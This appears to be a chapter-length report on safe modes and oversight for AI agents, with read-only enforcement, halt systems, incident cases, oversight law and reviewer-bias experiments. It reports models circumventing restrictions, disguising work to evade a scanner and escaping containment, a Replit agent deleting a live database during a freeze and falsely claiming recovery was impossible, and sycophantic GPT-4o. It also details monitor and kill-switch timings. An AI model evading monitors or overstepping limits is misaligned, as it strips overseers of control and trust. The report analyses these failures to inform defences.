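Engineers worked out most of these ideas long before AI agents existed. When a spacecraft's software detects a fault it cannot fix, it typically shuts down the scientific instruments, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. It keeps its power and radio on because without them nobody could restore it. NASA's nuclear-powered New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto, and controllers returned it to scientific work three days later. An AI system's safe mode must also preserve the logs and the channel through which people give it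 commands.

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, backs up a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller performs better but is too complicated for anyone to prove safe, whereas engineers can analyse the simple one thoroughly. A third component monitors the machine and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. In an aircraft, for example, the switch must happen before the aircraft stalls too close to the ground.

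The standards body SAE International defines a "minimal risk condition" for automated vehicles as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. On a motorway this might mean stopping on the hard shoulder, because a car stopped in a fast lane is still unsafe. In some vehicles a human driver takes over and brings the car to this condition, but a more highly automated vehicle must reach it by itself. An AI agent running overnight is in much the same position as the more highly automated vehicle, unless its operator has someone on duty.

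### Where to enforce the restriction

The easiest way to make an agent read-only is to write "do not change anything" in its instructions, but the model may follow something else in its context instead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model, designed to work alone for long periods, that was instructed to post its results only to an internal channel. The instructions for the public project it was working on called for publication on a code-sharing site. The model followed the project's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the technical restrictions that should have prevented this, where earlier models had given up.

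A better method is to put a check in the software that carries out the agent's requests, so that it refuses any request to change data. The agent cannot override this check by arguing, but the check has to recognise every kind of request that makes a change. Removing the agent's permission to change data is safer still. If the agent's database account can only read, the database will reject a deletion however the agent words or justifies it.

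PostgreSQL, a widely used database, lets an operator make an account's sessions read-only by default, but the account can switch that setting off for itself. Denying the account permission to write avoids this problem. The restriction still applies only to that account, so the agent can make changes if it finds a colleague's password in a file or asks another program to make them. If the agent holds a temporary pass that stays valid for an hour, withdrawing its permissions may take up to an hour to have any effect.

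The OpenAI case shows that technical restrictions can also fail. On another task, the same model disguised part of its work to get past an automatic scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session. An operator therefore needs both permissions that limit what the agent can do and a monitor that looks for attempts to get around them.

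### Planning-only modes in coding tools

Some coding tools offer a read-only mode for everyday use, with no alarm needed to trigger it. In plan mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code reads the files, may ask questions, and writes a plan of the changes it would make. The user can reject the plan, ask for a different one or approve it, and the agent starts editing only after approval. OpenAI's Codex has a read-only setting that relies on a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the operating system limits what a program can do.

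How well a read-only mode protects the user depends on how the tool enforces it. If the tool removes the agent's file editor but leaves it an unrestricted command line, the agent can still edit files.

Approving a plan is also a limited check, because the user has not seen the commands the agent will run. A plan to "clean up the old customer tables" could mean archiving them or deleting them. Once the user approves, the agent regains its usual permissions, and it may depart from the plan when it meets something unexpected. Planning modes are good at catching a misunderstood request before work begins, but they offer much less protection against mistakes in carrying it out. Other controls exist for those mistakes, such as Claude Code's fallback from automatic to manual approval.

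### A worked example: refunds triple overnight

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to decide refund requests. On an ordinary night it pays 20 refunds an hour, averaging £35 each. At 11 pm a new version goes live. It accepts any photograph of damage as proof, even one of a different product, and starts paying 60 refunds an hour.

The shop has set the agent to enter read-only mode when it pays more than 40 refunds in any 60 minutes. The threshold was chosen by weighing false alarms against missed problems. The count passes 40 at about 11.30 pm, when the agent has paid roughly 20 refunds too many, worth £700. Without the trigger, it would have paid 400 too many, worth £14,000, by the time staff arrived at 9 am.

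At 11.30 a small program outside the agent withdraws the credential for paying refunds and leaves the one for reading orders. The payment company completes three refunds that are already in progress, and their unique references prevent duplicate payments. The agent keeps reading requests and drafting decisions, while customers get a fixed message saying a person will decide. The shop does not let the agent write this message, because the agent might write "approved" and the customer would then expect the money.

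By 9 am there are 570 drafts. Checking them at three minutes each would take staff 28.5 hours. The shop can borrow from Simplex by having a separate program with no AI pay a refund if the courier has scanned the returned parcel and the item cost less than £50. If this rule settles two thirds of the requests, staff have 190 left to check, which would take 9.5 hours.

The delay between the alarm and the restriction limits what any alarm can achieve. Let *B* be the most the shop is willing to lose, *r* the fastest rate at which the agent can pay out money, and *d* the delay. The shop can lose up to *r* × *d* after the alarm, so the alarm has to go off before losses reach

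*B* − *r* × *d*.

Suppose *B* is £2,000 and the payment company caps refunds at £3,000 an hour. If the program acts within a minute, *r* × *d* is £50, and the shop can set the alarm to go off when losses reach £1,950. If the shop first has to wake a manager, who takes an hour to decide, *r* × *d* is £3,000, and no alarm setting can guarantee the £2,000 limit. The shop would have to lower the cap, or restrict the agent first and wake the manager afterwards.

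In the morning an engineer traces the fault to the 11 pm release and rolls the agent back, which does not recover the £700. She keeps the agent in read-only mode while she runs the old version on the overnight requests and compares its drafts with what staff decided. The finance manager then lets the agent make payments again, at first only for items under £50.

### Replit: a freeze with nothing behind it

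An agent can violate a restriction that exists only in its instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

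The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not recover the data. He tried one, and it worked. The agent had made the claim without testing the backups, and a less persistent user might have believed it and given up. Operators therefore need a way to restore data that does not depend on what the agent says is possible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent building software would work on data that customers did not depend on. It also said it was working on a planning-only mode, pointed users to its one-click restore, and changed the agent so that it must search Replit's documentation.

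Separating the databases was the most important of these changes because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores its instructions. A planning mode protects the data only while it is switched on. Making the agent search the documentation should make false claims about recovery less likely, but cannot rule them out. The public account rests largely on posts by Lemkin and Masad, which leave some technical details unclear, but the deletion proves that the agent could still write to the live database during the freeze.

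### Rolling back GPT-4o

Three months earlier, OpenAI had needed a different safe state, the previous version of its model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

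It made sense to change the instruction first. An instruction is a weak form of control, but OpenAI could change it within hours, which reduced the harm while the slower and more dependable rollback took effect. The rollback worked because the earlier version was still available and still suited the task. A rollback would not have helped the council, because every earlier version would have applied the abolished two-child limit.

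The rollback's trigger was its weakest part. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Users had the faulty version for several days before the rollback, which could not undo the advice they had already received.

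### OpenAI's training pauses and halt system

In 2026 OpenAI applied safe modes to much of its own research. In July, its models broke out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Engineers restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

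OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and that work on products for customers continued. Pausing only some work was less disruptive than a complete stop, but it required staff to know what each workload could reach.

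In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

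This takes a good deal of computing. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Inference compute is the computing used to run models rather than train them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If the share were half, the overhead would be about 10% of the total.

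The new arrangements were soon tested. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the job did not stop until two and a half hours after that. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. Detection was well within the August target, but the stop took far longer than the half hour that the August procedure allows for a serious alarm.

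OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. The news came just after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

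OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, sets out the resulting approach, including a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this system tracks every research workload that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails. According to 日本時事新聞, the 35-second delay occurs because the infrastructure stores permission checks for a short time, much like the temporary pass described earlier, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

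The halt is now the fastest step in the process. If the September alarm had led to a full half hour of deliberation and then a 35-second halt, the job would have ended about 49 minutes after the behaviour began, instead of nearly three hours. Noticing the problem and deciding what to do would have taken nearly all of those 49 minutes, so a faster halt would make little further difference. To save more time, OpenAI would have to let the monitor stop the work before a person has looked. It now does this in one case, when monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet.

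Deciding when to resume is harder to reduce to a number of minutes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI said it was still working towards that.

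OpenAI had earlier paused internal access to the long-running model too, and its tests before restoring access show what this evidence can look like. Researchers replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. OpenAI reported that these caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. Because a replay tests safeguards against past failures, it is weaker evidence about future ones. The model also does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay, so the absence of misbehaviour may be partly due to chance.

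### When stopping does harm

Some systems are dangerous to stop. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision and then tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, as it might after a minor crash, dragging her about six metres. During a power cut in the same city in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

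Both cases are reasons to design the stopped state as carefully as the normal one. EU law similarly requires that people be able to bring a high-risk AI system to a halt "in a safe state". Sometimes it is best to keep going. For the hours around the Pluto flyby, engineers changed the New Horizons spacecraft's response to faults so that it would try to recover and continue with its schedule, because waiting for instructions would have wasted a journey of more than nine years. OpenAI can let a failure of Control Room stop its research models because an interrupted training run can wait. A hospital could not accept the same design for a system that controls patients' medication unless staff were ready to take over at once.

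For systems that can safely pause, Chow's rule gives the break-even point. If the safe mode prevents all the harm from a real fault, it is worth entering when the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds the safe mode's hourly cost divided by the fault's hourly cost. At the online shop, a real fault costs £1,400 an hour. Read-only mode produces 60 drafts an hour, which take three hours of staff time to check and cost £60 at £20 an hour. The shop should therefore restrict the agent even if only about one alarm in 23 is genuine. This leaves out the possibly considerable annoyance to customers. If refunds had tripled because a manufacturer recalled a faulty kettle, hundreds of people with a good claim would have had to wait.

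Read-only mode also fails to prevent some harms. The sycophantic GPT-4o did damage through what it told people, and so did the Replit agent when it said that the data was gone. Removing permission to change records would not have prevented either harm. A read-only agent can also leak information if it can both read private files and request web pages, because it can send a file's contents to an outsider in a request. Even when the data is public, it can be hard to let an agent read without also letting it publish. In one incident that Condon reported, OpenAI's agents collected freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had asked them to do.

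An operator can reduce these risks by limiting what the agent can read, blocking its outside connections and having a person check its drafts before customers see them, but these limits make the agent less useful. OpenAI accepts some of this risk when its staff start using a new model for real work, because the model then has access to the internet, internal messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that at this stage the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, system-level safeguards and monitoring.

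The most practical objection is that people switch off a safe mode that interrupts them too often. At the shop's break-even point, staff would see 22 needless restrictions for every useful one, and they might well disable the trigger even though it was saving money. Uber's test cars show how serious this can be. Their software often reacted to hazards that were not there, so developers made it wait one second before braking hard. They had also switched off the car maker's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving. In March 2018 one of these cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. Federal investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, so the braking delay was one failing among several. But the developers had reduced the automatic protection while relying on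 that driver to watch the road.

Making each false stop less disruptive is safer than making the alarm less sensitive. The shop's simple refund rule does this by cutting the queue by two thirds without letting the suspect agent pay anyone. OpenAI says it has kept adjusting the monitor for its long-running model to cut unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. When that monitor pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and can continue if the alarm was false. This keeps interruptions short, but the person judging the alarm also wants the work finished. OpenAI has a stricter rule for serious alarms in training, where work must pause unless the safety, security and research teams can rule out a real problem. An operator could let users judge alarms about mistakes that are easy to reverse and apply the stricter rule to the rest.

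## What the law requires of human review, stop functions and explanations

The council and the online shop chose their own triggers and safe modes, but the law restricts some of these choices. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help public bodies decide who qualifies for benefits. Data protection law instead mostly gives people extra rights when a machine decides alone, so an organisation can sometimes avoid those rights by adding a person to the decision.

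The fictional council is in England and follows UK data protection law. A welfare office in France using the same software would have to follow the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### Article 14: what the supplier must make possible

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly sets design requirements for the provider. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

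Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. For instance, staff at the French office would need to know that the model misreads handwritten payslips and what a confidence score of 0.9 means in their set-up.

Article 14 also requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it. The article sets no limit on workload, and a warning in the manual will do little for a reviewer with 300 files to clear by evening.

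Under Article 14, an overseer must be able, in any particular situation, to leave the system unused or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Because being able to reverse a decision is enough, the article does not generally require a person to approve each decision in advance.

Overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The article does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what it would be in situations such as a car in traffic or a half-paid refund.

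A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16%. But two people looking at the same blurred picture of a near-double will tend to make the same mistake, so the figure could approach 40%. The rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained, if EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate.

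It is still unclear how an inspector would test compliance with these requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) described the relevant standards as still in development, and the EU later cited their delay as a reason for postponing the duties. In Spain, providers can consult the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from AESIA, the national AI supervisor.

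### Article 26: what the organisation using the system must do

Reviewers need their employer's permission to use the override button that Article 14 of the EU AI Act can give them. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

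Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. This is in effect a legal trigger for a safe mode, but the law sets no numerical threshold. A welfare office would struggle to ignore a rise from 3% to 40% in the share of some families' claims that reviewers correct, but it could much more easily explain away a rise from 3% to 6%. It is also unclear whether read-only mode would count as suspension, since staff would still be working from the system's drafts.

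The deployer must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. That is long enough for most individual complaints, but if an auditor discovers in month ten that awards have been drifting since month one, the early records may be gone. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

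Banks get a concession on monitoring. They fulfil that duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

An organisation cannot escape these duties by adding a reviewer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, a point the law firm Arthur Cox highlights. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively.

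### Article 86: a right to an explanation

Someone who has lost a benefit or a job may care more about the reasons than about the power to override the system. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as benefits, credit, hiring and policing. Annex III also lists critical infrastructure, but the right doesn't extend to those systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

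The right applies even if the machine did not decide alone, so it can help a claimant whose file a person reviewed, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR overshadows it. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

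### When the EU duties begin

Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply. It postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation. The unofficial copy of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A court may have to decide whether the right can be used before then, because a claimant could argue that Annex III already identifies the systems, and a deployer could reply that none of them is legally high-risk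 yet.

A system already on the market before the new date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the regulation's preamble, this exemption also covers further units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. A private lender could therefore run an old scoring system indefinitely without having to appoint competent overseers under Article 26, and it would have a reason not to redesign the system even if its decisions were drifting.

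The Omnibus also weakened a general training duty that already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they now have to support staff in developing that knowledge but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Article 26's stricter requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent remains, but it does not apply until the end of 2027.

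### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

Until the AI Act's duties begin, the main source of legal requirements in this area is the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out three conditions for it to apply: the decision must be about an individual, rest solely on automated processing, and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the outcome.

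In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU partly closed an apparent loophole in the word "solely". A bank could have a computer score every applicant and an employee sign every refusal, then say that the employee had decided. In the case itself, a lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because any harm came from the independent choices of those who used its scores.

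The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Treating the calculation as only a preparatory step would have left a gap in the law. The agency would have had no duty to explain the score because it had not made the lending decision, and the lender could not have explained a formula it did not have.

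"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, and the lender's override rate alone could not show whether the standard was met. A court would also need to know what else the loan officers read and whether they could realistically have decided otherwise. The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it is less certain to apply to a recommendation from an organisation's own software, though the same reasoning could fit.

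### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much the person is entitled to know. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* traces that question to another provision, Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The question reached the Court after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract following an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) notes that she would have paid only €10 a month. The information the credit company gave her about her data had suggested that her credit was good.

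The CJEU (2025) ruled that a company that automatically assesses a person's credit must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. An algorithm or another complex formula is not enough, because few people could understand it, and a detailed account of every step would not be concise enough.

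In the council example, a letter giving the award formula would probably not help the mother of three, but this kind of explanation would show her the mistake: "we counted two children; with three, your award would be £20 a week higher". The words "actually applied" also matter because they make faithfulness part of the legal test. Experiments are needed to find out whether such reports also help a reviewer.

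Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the Court requires a company to take the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court instead of refusing on its own judgment. The authority or court then weighs the two sides' interests.

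### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK and California

The UK has moved away from Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided they give the person information about the decision and a chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. These provisions have been in force since 5 February 2026.

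Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate things such as a person's finances, health or behaviour. The Act does not further define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

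California's privacy regulator has written a fuller test of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the outcome. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. They must then give notice, explain on request how the technology was used, and usually let people opt out. In many cases, a business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

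A reviewer who approves a refusal after eight seconds without opening the file would fail California's test because she has not analysed anything. She would probably fail the UK's too, but a lawyer would have to base that argument on a single adjective. The council's reviewer who rang the claimant about his second job would pass both tests, though California's rules apply only to certain businesses, not to public bodies.

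| Law | When it applies | What it requires of the human role | Numbers it sets for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Ability to understand, override and stop; competence, training, authority and support | Two people for some biometric matches; logs for six months |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since 2018 | Enough human involvement that the decision is not "solely" automated | None |
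| UK Act of 2025 | Since 5 February 2026 | "Meaningful human involvement" | None |
| California's rules | In force; compliance by 1 January 2027 | Knowledge, analysis and authority | None |

None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate for reviewers, a minimum time per case, a confidence score that must trigger review or a share of decisions to audit. Some of this restraint is sensible, because a single statutory threshold for escalation would be wrong for most systems. But the laws also do not require operators to measure and publish their reviewers' catch rate, which a law could do without setting a minimum.

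### Whether mandates legitimise flawed systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies and objects to the whole approach on two grounds. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of oversight helps governments justify adopting faulty or controversial algorithms and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility to front-line staff. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, connects this to Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the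 decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to submit that case for public approval.

The EDPS reached a similar diagnosis in its 2025 paper, which lists twelve mistaken assumptions:

- **About the technology:** the system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **About people and machines together:** automation does not sway human judgment; a supervised decision is not an automated one; operators have the authority to decide; a human and a machine together do better than either alone; operators have working means to override; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's defects.
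- **About people:** operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

The paper uses illustrative cases rather than a systematic review, so it shows that each assumption can fail but not how often. One case is a profiling tool that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019. Advisers could formally override its classification of job seekers, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

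Article 26 addresses this case fairly directly, since an adviser whose manager forbids overrides lacks the necessary authority. The best reply to Green is that a mandate of this kind creates duties an inspector can check. The inspector can establish whether reviewers had training, whether they could change a decision and whether the logs exist, and could find a breach without first proving that any particular decision was wrong.

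The reply works less well for Australia's Robodebt scheme, another of the paper's cases. Staff there could override automated welfare debts but worked under targets that rewarded volume. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, access to information, freedom to act, and fitting intentions. Articles 14 and 26 address the first three but do not expressly prohibit performance targets that punish careful review, although an inspector might argue that staff under such targets lack the "necessary support".

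Green's second objection is strongest where human involvement takes a decision outside the rules, as it can under the GDPR, the UK Act and California's rules. An organisation can then avoid those rules by appointing a reviewer, and the courts have to decide whether the review is genuine. The AI Act removes that incentive, because a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person signs off its decisions. Even so, Article 14 gives oversight a special role where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. This comes close to assuming that people can make up for a system's defects, and a provider could be tempted to leave a known weakness for the deployer's reviewers to catch. The provider must still meet the other requirements, but the Act does not make it prove that reviewers would catch the errors that remain.

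## Can reviewers catch wrong decisions? Controlled experiments

The law does not specify how many wrong decisions a reviewer must catch. Experimenters can plant errors and measure what share of them people catch. They can also show the same error to two randomly assigned groups under different conditions to learn what makes people miss it. Where the results are detailed enough to calculate a catch rate, it is usually below half.

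### One wrong mark under two labels

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a very easy checking task. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise in the teacher's own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was too harsh for some exercises, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, either that a colleague had proposed the mark or that an AI grading system had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

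When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' region, subject and background, the difference was 0.3 points, which put the AI group 22% further from the fair mark. When the proposal was too lenient, the distances were 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The teachers therefore deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the proposal was too harsh. If benefits staff behaved the same way, they would be least likely to correct an AI when it had given a claimant too little.

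The label explains only a small part of the gap, though. A teacher who counted the right answers would have had no gap, and one who left the proposed 5 unchanged would have had a gap of 3. Even with the colleague's label, the average gap was nearly half that size for harsh marks and nearly two thirds for lenient ones. Some teachers may have been rewarding effort rather than missing the error. But Goulas and colleagues conclude that the proposed mark strongly influenced teachers in general, and most of that influence had nothing to do with AI.

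The extra effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these teachers and the rest were uncertain, but they don't support choosing an office's most technically confident staff as reviewers.

The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that the AI was competent. Yet they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. The teachers gave these ratings only after they had marked the exercise.

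### Wrong advice to trained doctors

Most reviewers have no list of right answers to check against, which makes their task harder. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of checking in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The study included 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors could see the unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

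Doctors with the unaltered suggestions scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones. Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average loss. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a flawed suggestion may have been larger still.

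Qazi and colleagues call this automation bias, but the trial does not show that the doctors trusted the AI too much, because wrong information can mislead people whatever its source. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Sánchez also points out that every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the result cannot show whether training reduces the harm. The trial also had no group that worked without suggestions, so part of the 14-point difference may be due to the doctors with flawed suggestions getting less help, rather than to the errors misleading them.

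To isolate a bias towards machines, researchers have to keep the wrong advice the same and change only its apparent source. Goulas and colleagues did that, and found that attributing the advice to a machine had an extra effect for harsh marks but not for lenient ones. An operator's reminder that the machine is fallible might help reviewers who give it too much credit, but it will do little for reviewers who have no independent way to tell that the advice is wrong.

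The best-known earlier result comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82% and 46%, so even they misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

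Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the study did not compare these results with unaided reading. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate regardless of the suggestion.

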